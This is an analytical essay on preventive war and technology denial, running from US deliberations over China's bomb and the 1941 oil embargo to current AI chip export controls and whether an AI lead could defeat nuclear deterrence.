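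In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman ask Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, whether he would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and predicted that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb.

In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, proposed sending commandos. Kennedy, who had approved the disastrous landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs two years earlier, asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as the nuclear site at Baotou without being shot down. The Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional air strikes in December, after Kennedy's assassination. The plan needed so many flights that the Chiefs suggested examining a nuclear attack instead.

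Robert Johnson, a planner in the State Department, doubted that the Chinese bomb justified a preventive attack. In an October 1963 study, he argued that China would remain much more vulnerable to American weapons than the United States would be to Chinese ones. Even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not remove "this basic asymmetry", he wrote, as quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). He expected China to use its bomb mainly to deter attacks on its own territory and to gain some prestige in Asia.

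In April 1964 Johnson compared four kinds of attack: American air strikes, Taiwanese air strikes, sabotage by agents already in China, and a parachute raid from Taiwan. American bombers would have to fly a great many missions, and Taiwan couldn't carry out an air raid without help that the United States would be unable to hide. There were no suitable agents in China. A team of 100 parachutists might badly damage a plant but would not completely destroy it. Johnson thought a successful attack would delay China by perhaps four or five years, and that China would probably rebuild underground. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He did see a real benefit in removing the immediate reason for India, and possibly Japan, to build their own bombs.

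President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers met on 15 September 1964, when a Chinese nuclear test seemed close. They preferred to let it happen rather than attack alone and without provocation, and the president agreed. They left open the options of attacking during a wider war and approaching Moscow again. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, that Chinese weapons had no importance against the Soviet Union or the United States. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

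Radioactive debris from the test showed that American intelligence had misunderstood the programme. Analysts had assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and had mistaken the plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. The bomb used enriched uranium from Lanzhou, which had begun producing satisfactory material in January 1964. Robert Johnson had said that year that the Lanzhou plant might be impossible to finish. Baotou was built to make a uranium compound used in enrichment, so a raid there might have disrupted China's supply of bomb material but would have left the enrichment plant at Lanzhou intact.

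Historians still disagree about how close the United States came to attacking. Bundy, who had favoured forceful options at the time, later dismissed the discussions as just talk, and the historian Lawrence Freedman doubts that Kennedy had a specific action in mind. Burr and Richelson show that the planning went further than Bundy admitted, but they found no order to attack and no partner willing to share the risk. President Johnson was also running for re-election as the candidate of peace and wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam.

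Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good. China behaved much as the State Department had predicted, so they are probably right. But restraint also did some harm, because the Chinese bomb strengthened the case for an Indian one, and India tested its first nuclear device in 1974.

### The Soviet threat to China in 1969

The Soviet Union rejected American proposals for joint action against China in 1964. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on the Ussuri River, and the fighting spread to Central Asia in August. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites. Soviet officials asked communist governments in Europe similar questions.

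President Nixon had already told his advisers that it would be against American interests to let the Soviet Union smash China. The journalist Patrick Tyler has claimed that Nixon seriously considered quietly supporting a Soviet attack, but the Nixon administration publicly discouraged one. On 5 September a senior State Department official said that the United States would be deeply concerned if the quarrel became a major war.

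China took the threat seriously enough that its leaders left Beijing in October and its forces went on alert. But Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, had met his Soviet counterpart at Beijing airport on 11 September, and border talks began on 20 October.

The Soviet Union may never have intended to attack China. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister wanted a massive nuclear strike while other leaders resisted. His account is second-hand, and spreading rumours of an attack was a good way to frighten China into negotiating. Burr and Richelson don't reach a conclusion about Soviet intentions.

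A strike would have been more dangerous for the Soviet Union in 1969 than for the United States in 1964, because by then China could retaliate. It had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and had missiles that could reach cities in the Soviet Far East. A few surviving weapons could have killed hundreds of thousands of people, and the Soviet army might then have faced a long war against the most populous country in the world.

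### What makes a state consider an attack

Attacks on the nuclear facilities of countries that do not yet have nuclear weapons are fairly rare. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, the political scientists Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) looked for a pattern in the cases from 1941 to 2000 by comparing pairs of states in which one could have attacked the other's facilities. They counted serious consideration of an attack as well as actual attacks.

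Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state is more likely to attack another country, or seriously consider it, if the two have already fought, if the other country is highly autocratic, and if their foreign policy interests are very different. The coefficient for earlier violent conflict was 2.845 (standard error 1.006), and other researchers got the same figures when they reran the original code on the original data. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

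A government's fear of a future capability depends heavily on who it expects to have it, so an expected shift in power can't explain the pattern alone. A successful nuclear weapons programme would shift power towards the country that runs it, yet most of the roughly 30 countries that have at least explored building the bomb never faced an attack. Britain and France both produced nuclear weapons, but the United States didn't bomb their programmes, because it didn't expect either country to use the weapons against it.

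Kennedy's fear of China fits all three of Fuhrmann and Kreps's conditions. American and Chinese troops had fought in Korea, China was a dictatorship, and the two governments opposed each other across Asia. But those conditions still held when President Johnson decided not to attack, so they help explain why the United States made plans but not why it shelved them.

In *All Options on the Table* (2021), Rachel Whitlark attributes that difference to the beliefs leaders hold when they take office. She argues that their views on how dangerous the spread of nuclear weapons is, and on whether a particular opponent can be deterred, influence whether they consider force. Kennedy believed that a nuclear China would be intolerable, while Johnson was less alarmed. Whitlark looks for evidence of these beliefs from before a leader took office, to avoid inferring them from the decision she wants to explain.

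The comparison between Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson is persuasive, but the two presidents differed in more than their beliefs. Kennedy probably never saw Robert Johnson's first study and died before the second was finished. He might have changed his mind after reading them, or after Moscow refused again in 1964. Lyndon Johnson also had an election and Vietnam to worry about. Leaders' beliefs seem to explain who asks for military options better than what those leaders would finally have ordered.

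Fuhrmann and Kreps find that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation does not appear to deter attacks. They conclude that states will accept substantial harm if they consider the threat serious enough. But their study leaves out targets that already had nuclear weapons, so it can't show whether the fear of nuclear retaliation deters an attack. When retaliation was obviously likely, officials may also have dropped plans before anyone wrote them down, and the study would miss those cases.

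Governments that expected an attack may never have started a programme, or may have hidden it well enough that no rival considered bombing it. The data would not show either case as a success for threats or secrecy. The recorded cases, like the 16 attacks in Kreps and Fuhrmann's other study, are also not independent of one another. Historians have detailed records of Kennedy's discussions of China but know far less about what Soviet leaders said in 1969.

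## Can a leader shut rivals out without attacking them?

From 1949, the United States tried to keep Western technology out of Soviet factories, though it never bombed the Soviet Union's atomic plants. Denying a rival technology works best when the rival needs something that few suppliers make and that would take years to replace. The rival can still build its weapon or train its AI model, but it pays more and finishes later.

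Denial fails if the rival finds a substitute, smuggles in what it needs, or retaliates until the leader gives way. Successful denial weakens the leader's motive for a preventive attack by slowing a rival that is catching up, but it can also be dangerous because the rival may then expect its own position to get worse. If export controls would cut the rival's chance of winning a war from 70% to 50%, it would face the same choice as the declining state in the earlier worked example, and if the losses from war were the same, it would do better to attack now.

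### CoCom

In 1949 the United States and several Western European governments set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in Paris to agree on what not to sell to the Soviet bloc. CoCom was not based on a treaty and had no power to punish anyone. Its members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods with military uses, and any member could veto an exception. It had 17 members, including Japan, when they dissolved it in March 1994.

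CoCom's members often quarrelled over the lists. The Americans usually wanted longer ones than the Europeans, who had more trade with the East to lose. In 1957 Britain stopped applying the stricter limits that CoCom had set for China. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, but he gave up within months because their governments backed the sales.

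The Soviet Union got round the controls by copying and smuggling. In the late 1960s it decided to base its main computers on IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. The first copies appeared in 1972, when IBM was already selling the next generation. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied milling equipment that a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. The sale caused outrage in Washington when it became public in 1987, though Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived.

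Soviet computing stayed years behind American computing. CoCom's export controls probably contributed, but Soviet planners also rewarded factories for output and gave them little reason to try new designs, and it is hard to separate the two causes. The controls did not provoke a war. The Soviet Union had its own oil and atomic bomb, and the controls threatened to slow its progress rather than cause it to collapse.

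### The oil embargo on Japan

Japan, which had been at war in China since 1937, bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In 1940 the Americans restricted sales of aviation fuel and scrap metal. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, so Japan could not pay for oil without American permission. Britain took similar steps, as did the Dutch authorities who controlled the oilfields of the East Indies.

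On 31 July Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told Emperor Hirohito that Japan's oil would last two years, or 18 months if there was a war. Just over four months later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, to keep the American fleet from interfering while it seized the East Indies and the rest of South-East Asia.

Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt meant to cut off the oil completely. Irvine Anderson and Jonathan Utley argue that he wanted officials to keep releasing some money for oil, and that Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, and his colleagues never did. By the time Roosevelt found out, giving way would have looked weak. Waldo Heinrichs thinks Roosevelt intended a full embargo, partly to discourage Japan from attacking the Soviet Union.

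They also disagree about how much the embargo mattered. Michael Barnhart traces the war to a search for economic self-sufficiency that Japanese officers had begun after the First World War. Japan's leaders had resolved on 2 July, before the freeze, to advance south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. These leaders also faced a power shift that the embargo had not caused. Japan's navy was about 70% as strong as America's in late 1941, but its planners expected this to fall to about 30% by 1944 as new American ships entered service.

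The embargo probably didn't create Japan's wish to take South-East Asia, but it gave Japan a deadline for deciding. Some naval leaders doubted that Japan could win a long war, but they found it much harder to argue for waiting while fuel was running down. A deal was still possible in principle. In November Japan offered to leave southern Indochina in return for oil, and the US secretary of state, Cordell Hull, considered a three-month truce with limited supplies before dropping the idea. The Americans also wanted Japan out of China, which the Japanese army would not accept.

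### What the United States keeps from China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. The Dutch company ASML doesn't sell China its most advanced chip-printing machines either, according to the Bank of Finland research institute BOFIT (2026).

American policy has since changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall within the limits, and three months later it allowed them again (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20 but two generations behind Nvidia's best, according to the Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.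 The two newer generations, Blackwell and Rubin, remain banned.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the conditions that followed in January. Nvidia could ship China at most half as many H200s as it sold to US customers, independent US laboratories had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25% tariff on them. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

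Beijing then held up the sales because it wanted companies to use Chinese processors. Reuters reported that several large internet firms had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, about 2% of its revenue according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion would cover 600,000 chips only at $4,000 each, and such chips normally sell for tens of thousands. Most of the 600,000 may have been sold in other quarters or not yet paid for, or the number may be too high. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped the shipments, but gave no reason.

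### Renting and smuggling

Chinese companies could still rent chips they could not legally buy, as long as the data centre was in another country. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppliers also need licences for most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

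Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until February 2027 to get a licence or drop those customers. Computing for shopping and social media recommendations is exempt. Alibaba and ByteDance also build advanced AI models, so officials will have to work out whether the chips they rent are being used for recommendations or for building those models.

Smugglers are harder to regulate. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* describes a US officer who went to a South-East Asian warehouse to check a company's servers and found dummies with stickers peeled from the real ones. Prosecutors allege that the company had sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China. The United States had only eight such officers worldwide in 2025 and expects to have 20 by the end of 2026.

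Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total computing power. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because the researchers had to infer undetected smuggling from known cases. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so the chips reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would nearly match the estimated smuggled total.

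### How China has hit back

In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these materials in chips and military equipment, and most observers saw the ban as retaliation for American chip controls. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium but only 36% of its mined antimony. Its control over supply therefore varies considerably by mineral.

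In April 2025, China answered Trump's tariffs with restrictions on rare earths, metals used in the magnets of motors and missiles. It extended the restrictions that October. Under a truce that followed, China suspended many of them for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have applied its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it. Retaliation therefore loosened American controls, though the main ban, on the best chips, remained in place.

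China's Commerce Ministry complained that the November 2026 rule on rented chips broke an understanding between Trump and Xi Jinping, and threatened countermeasures. A week later it extended the suspension of the mineral ban to 27 January 2027. The trade truce and the pause on the wider rare earth controls both end on 10 January. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that a ban on sales to American military users stayed in force throughout. China has reason to be careful with its mineral controls, its strongest leverage, because using them would end a truce that also protects Chinese exporters and would encourage other countries to open mines.

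### What the controls have done to Chinese computing power

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that 24% of China's AI computing power this year comes from chips it rents abroad and 22% from smuggled chips, according to Mint. Closing both gaps in the export controls would therefore remove almost half of that computing power.

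Chinese manufacturers could not soon replace Nvidia's chips. Their output is growing, but more slowly than Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. David Feith, a former White House official, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's.

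Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, blames the controls for pushing China to build its own chip industry. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that he told members of Congress in December that banning all sales would speed this up. He is right that scarcity gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei. But Beijing was subsidising chipmaking well before 2022, and in 2026 it turned away American chips that its own companies wanted. Steady sales would therefore probably not have kept China dependent on Nvidia, which also has a financial interest in Huang's argument.

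### What they have done to Chinese AI models

The effect on models is much smaller than on chips. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, reports that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months as methods improve. China has roughly a sixth as much computing power as the United States, so if nothing else mattered, its developers would reach each level of ability about 21 months after the Americans. They are actually six or seven months behind.

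Chinese developers have made up much of the difference by building on American work and making their own models more efficient. BOFIT attributes the focus on efficiency to the export controls and tighter financing. Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology, told a congressional committee that government priorities also contributed. He thinks Beijing cares more than Washington does about using AI in factories and machines.

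The controls are only one reason for the lag that remains. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and Chinese companies could hardly have matched that even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips. But Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has said that money was never his company's difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek is unusually well funded, so money may still be a difficulty for its Chinese competitors.

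Nobody can observe what the gap would have been without controls, so any single figure for their effect would be a guess, though a few months is plausible. Strict enforcement of the November rule would give a better test. At Egan's rate, losing 46% of its computing power would set China back by about seven months, but the same calculation overstates the present gap about threefold, so an extra two or three months may be more realistic. If Chinese companies lose their rented and smuggled chips and the gap still stays the same through 2027, the case for the controls will look much weaker.

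### Is denial safer than attack?

Denying technology to a rival kills nobody, and a government can reverse it. The United States could let China have more chips by issuing export licences, whereas Israel could not undo its destruction of Iraq's reactor. Licences also suit the gradual bargains in Powell's analysis, because a government can approve a few thousand chips at a time and stop if the other side breaks the agreement. The target can also retaliate without going to war, as China did by banning mineral exports.

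But that flexibility makes American promises less believable. The rules on Nvidia's chips have changed repeatedly since early 2025, so Chinese officials have little reason to rely on a licence lasting. The sensible response is to stockpile chips, smuggle them and build a domestic industry whatever Washington offers, which is roughly what China has done.

The more serious objection is that denial may lead the target to attack sooner. In *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, the historian Chris Miller expects the new rule to put China's AI ambitions further out of reach. If he is right, Chinese leaders may conclude that their position will only get worse.

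China has responded to four years of US chip controls with trade retaliation but has not attacked. This is only partly reassuring, because China was getting nearly half its computing power through gaps in the controls. Japan also put up with a partial embargo for a year, then went to war after the embargo became almost complete. The United States has only just begun trying to make its chip controls that tight.

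China's position still differs from Japan's because oil runs out, while the chips China already owns will keep working for years and Chinese factories make more. Tighter controls would leave China further behind, but they would not halt its armed forces by a known date. An attack would also risk nuclear war with the United States.

### Taiwan's chip plants

TSMC makes most of the world's best AI chips in Taiwan, which China claims and has threatened to take by force. In 1941 Japan could seize the oil that others refused to sell it, which raises the question of whether China might do the same with chips. In 2022, months before the October controls, the Chinese economist Chen Wenling, who was not speaking for the government, said that China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia.

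Seizing TSMC's plants would probably not get China the chips. An oilfield can work again once engineers repair the wells, but the plants need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals, American software and thousands of skilled employees. After an invasion, the foreign suppliers would almost certainly stop deliveries, and some of the employees would flee or refuse to help.

China could still gain relative to the United States if the plants stopped working. American companies depend on them for nearly all their AI chips, while the controls already keep the best ones from China. Tighter controls reduce what China would lose from a war that closed the plants and increase what the United States would lose. This argument is better than the one about seizure, but it accounts for only a small part of the damage such a war would do. China still buys large numbers of less advanced Taiwanese chips for its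 phones, cars and computers, and depends on the sea trade that a war would interrupt.

There is little direct evidence that chip controls make an invasion more likely. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in Paris in which the team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of an invasion. The announcement reflected what the game's designers believed, and they concede that the game is a flawed way to predict the future. China's claim to Taiwan is also decades older than the chipmaker TSMC, founded in 1987, so the controls didn't create China's aim, though they may affect when its leaders think an attack would be worthwhile.

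New chip plants outside Taiwan would reduce what the United States stands to lose. TSMC already makes some advanced chips in Arizona, but moving a large share of production there will take years. Until then, chip controls are most likely to contribute to an attack if Chinese leaders become convinced that the United States is about to turn its AI lead into lasting military dominance. They would then face a deadline, as Japan did in 1941, even though the chips they already had would still work.

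## Could AI give its first owner lasting dominance?

Export controls may help the United States stay ahead in AI, but a state can be well ahead without being able to dominate everyone else. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). He defined it as a level of technological and other advantages that would let its holder achieve "complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025).

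Four conditions must all hold for AI to give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). The owner's AI must be far more capable than anyone else's. The owner must turn that capability into usable power, such as weapons or wealth. The owner must also be able to prevent or block nuclear retaliation. Finally, the lead must last long enough for the owner to use it and then keep rivals from recovering.

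The United States had a large lead during its atomic monopoly of 1945–49, but not a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), because it had too few bombs and the monopoly was too short.

### Could AI research speed itself up?

American AI models are six or seven months ahead of Chinese ones, which is probably too small a lead for domination at the present pace of progress. Those who think the gap could become much larger usually expect an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system that is good at AI research helps to build a better one, which does the research faster and helps to build one that is better still. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that this loop could involve software, the design of chips and the factories that make them. Software would probably improve fastest because new code doesn't require a new factory.

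Whether the process sustains itself depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose AI's first contribution to research improves AI by 10 points on some scale, and each gain then produces another 0.8 times as large. The gains shrink (10, 8, 6.4) and eventually add up to 50 points, after which progress again depends on people and new chips. If each gain is instead 1.2 times the one before, the gains keep growing until chips, electricity or another input runs short.

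Sceptics expect the multiplier to be below 1, or to fall below it soon. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Miles Brundage and Grace Werner, who point to diminishing returns from adding computing power and data. Better algorithms might make up for this, but their returns could diminish too.

If the loop did take off, a short lead could become a very large gap. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, ten times the usual pace, is likely if developers keep scaling up AI without agreeing to slow down. Suppose the leader's progress speeds up tenfold once its AI reaches a certain level, and the laggard's AI reaches that level seven months later. In those seven months, the leader makes as much progress as it would previously have made in 70 months, or nearly six years. The laggard then speeds up too, but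 the wider gap in ability remains.

The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle whether this has begun. Rendall and colleagues think we may be seeing its early stages, because AI agents that write code now play a crucial role in AI engineering. In February 2026, four OpenAI staff (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues) wrote in *AI and International Security* that the case for AI substantially advancing science was getting stronger, but they found very few measurements of its effect and no sound way to project it. Faster progress would not prove that the loop sustains itself, because it could also come from the many more chips that companies are buying.

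The steady lag between American and Chinese models doesn't count against an explosion either. In the example above, the laggard stays exactly seven months behind while the gap in ability grows tenfold. A widening gap in test scores would be better evidence, but the widening that Artificial Analysis reported may be due to its new tests. AI is clearly helping to build AI, but there is no good public evidence that the multiplier is above 1.

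### How large would the gap have to be?

The leader may need to be far ahead of its rivals to dominate them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbered levels of AI capability. The owner of a level 30 system might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. If so, being first to AGI would matter much less than the size of the lead at that point.

Pruet and colleagues describe how a smaller gap might matter. In war, an attractive move may turn out several decisions later to be a trap. If the trap closes at the tenth step, an AI planner that can look nine steps ahead will recommend the move, while one that can look eleven steps ahead can set the trap. Slightly better planning could then bring a sudden jump in what an army can do. This argument is plausible for a battle, but many military surprises depend on luck and missing information, which looking further ahead doesn't remove.

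An intelligence explosion could also take away the leader's advantage. A state has a decisive strategic advantage only if it controls its own AI, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that very fast progress makes loss of control more likely. The leader would have less time to check whether each new system did what its makers intended before using it to build the next.

### Turning a lead into power

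According to CNAS, AGI would make its owner more powerful only if it could do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. CNAS lists five ways AGI could change the balance between the United States and China: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political effects. Loss of control would hurt the leading country, and the political effects could too, for example if automation caused mass unemployment and unrest.

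James Fearon, whose model of preventive war appeared earlier, gives practical reasons to doubt that AI would bring its first owner lasting dominance in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Suppose AGI invents a brilliant way to use swarms of drones. The armed forces still need factories to build the drones and soldiers who have trained with them. They also have to make thousands of small decisions, and the people making them disagree and keep information to themselves. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it, and compared the problem to serving a feast to someone whose jaw is wired shut.

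In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) is more optimistic about speed. He predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold, even without better robots, because so much of the work is done at desks. He bases this on the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28–48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21–22%. The remaining 31–51% is the direct cost of what they sell, including materials and factory labour.

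Those figures support a smaller saving than Pimpale predicts. If AI made research and administration free, costs would fall by only about half to two-thirds. A tenfold reduction would also require direct costs to fall by roughly 70–80%. Pimpale gives some reason to think they could fall a long way. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But rockets also need metal, fuel and test flights, and AI can't do much to lower their price.

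Cyberweapons could avoid most of these delays because nobody has to manufacture them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists an AI-enabled cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure as a possible "superweapon". Fearon accepts that a state able to disable its enemy's military networks while protecting its own might gain a great deal in conventional war, at least for a while. A state with a large AI lead would therefore probably gain power over computers long before it could build new fleets of weapons.

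### Preventing nuclear retaliation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage". Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower rivals in most contests but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would let it overcome those weapons too, so only this second level would be a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) over a nuclear-armed rival.

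The obstacle is second-strike capability, the ability of a country's nuclear forces to survive an attack and inflict unacceptable damage in return. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed it on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. Lalwani said an attacker could defeat it by destroying all the rival's nuclear weapons, cutting the communications that carry the order to fire, or shooting down the missiles that survived.

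#### Submarines

Nuclear-armed submarines are probably the hardest weapons to destroy. Winter-Levy explains that they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, that seawater blocks radar, and that they are quiet enough to collide with each other by accident. An AI system might find them by combining many faint signals, including sound, the slight disturbance that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, and surface wakes that satellite radar might detect. Underwater drones could then follow each submarine. Pimpale would add satellites carrying lasers, some of which could detect submarines up to 200 metres down, though only in clear weather.

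The defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines to create false targets. Russian and Chinese submarines generally operate near their own coasts, where those countries could attack the drones. Fearon relays a suggestion that, if the oceans became transparent, Russia could move missile submarines to Lake Baikal and the United States could use Lake Superior.

During parts of the Cold War, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy mentions this as evidence that submarines can become vulnerable for a time. He also cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. An intelligence explosion could make that forecast badly wrong. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensing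 tenfold by 2030, so that the following decade brings a century's worth of progress. At that pace, 20 years of progress would take two years, although research on hiding submarines might speed up as well.

#### Mobile launchers and silos

Russia and China also put missiles on large lorries, which can hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. A fleet of radar satellites could watch the roads day and night, and AI could help tell the launchers from ordinary traffic. But the attacker has to know where each launcher will be when the warhead lands, not just where it was when the satellite passed, and the defender can fill the roads with decoys.

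Missile silos don't move, and modern missiles are accurate enough to threaten them with smaller warheads than before. Pimpale thinks that very low-yield warheads could cut a disarming strike's death toll from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders less reluctant to order one. The warheads would have to arrive before the defender could fire. He estimates that a submarine-launched missile on a low path could travel 2,000 km in about ten minutes.

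#### Command networks

An attacker might try to disable the computers and radios that control a defender's weapons. Fearon thinks the defender could protect them by keeping key systems off outside networks, using randomised code tables on paper, and programming the missiles' targets before launch. He also points out that the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender restored control.

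Silencing a government might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for use if an attack has destroyed the country's leadership. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, called "dead hand", to allow retaliation after such an attack.

#### Missile defence

An attacker with a good missile defence would not need to destroy all of its rival's weapons. The main difficulty has been cost. In Pimpale's illustration, each new missile costs $1 million and each interceptor costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. He then supposes that AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000. That is a hundredfold fall, but he predicts only a tenfold saving, which would make the two prices equal. The side with the missiles could also add cheap decoys. If the laggard were only months behind in AI, it would soon get much of the same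 saving on its missiles.

Even a perfect shield against missiles would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon suggests a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes, or release underwater drones near ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defences.

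### How sure would an attacker have to be?

An attacker needs all of its attacks to work at about the same time. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, it has only a 60% chance of destroying all ten. To raise that to 90%, it needs about a 99% chance against each. If the rival also has 100 mobile launchers, a 99% chance against each launcher gives only a 37% chance of destroying all 100. Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single surviving submarine could destroy many of the attacker's cities.

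The attacker might do better than these figures suggest if the chances were linked. For example, a breakthrough in sensors could expose every submarine at once, but a hidden fault in those sensors could then leave them all undetected, and the attacker could not rule this out by rehearsing the whole operation. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the location of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have good reason to doubt it, because there would be no earlier strike of this kind to check the system against.

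Fearon concludes that AGI is unlikely to make a disarming strike reliable against well-prepared nuclear forces. He would make an exception if AI could control people's minds, but thinks nuclear weapons might then be among the smaller worries. He argues that if we assume AI could have any power that physics permits, we can imagine endless threats and no protection against them. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable. They suggest that people speculating about how superintelligence would disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

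A government can't learn from either argument how likely such powers are. Speed is a more concrete problem for Fearon's case, because many of his countermeasures would take years. A state can't design a new torpedo or dig new tunnels in the few months that a very fast intelligence explosion might allow. Lalwani also says a fast takeoff could change the calculation about deterrence.

Some countermeasures are much quicker. A frightened government could send more submarines to sea, scatter its mobile launchers, or prepare to fire as soon as its sensors indicated an attack. These steps would make a disarming strike harder but an accidental nuclear war more likely. With them, Russia and China could probably keep some ability to retaliate even if American AI advanced fairly rapidly. A country with only a few submarines or launchers might not be able to. Disarming such a country would give the leader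 great power over it, but not a DSA while larger nuclear powers could still retaliate.

### Would the lead last?

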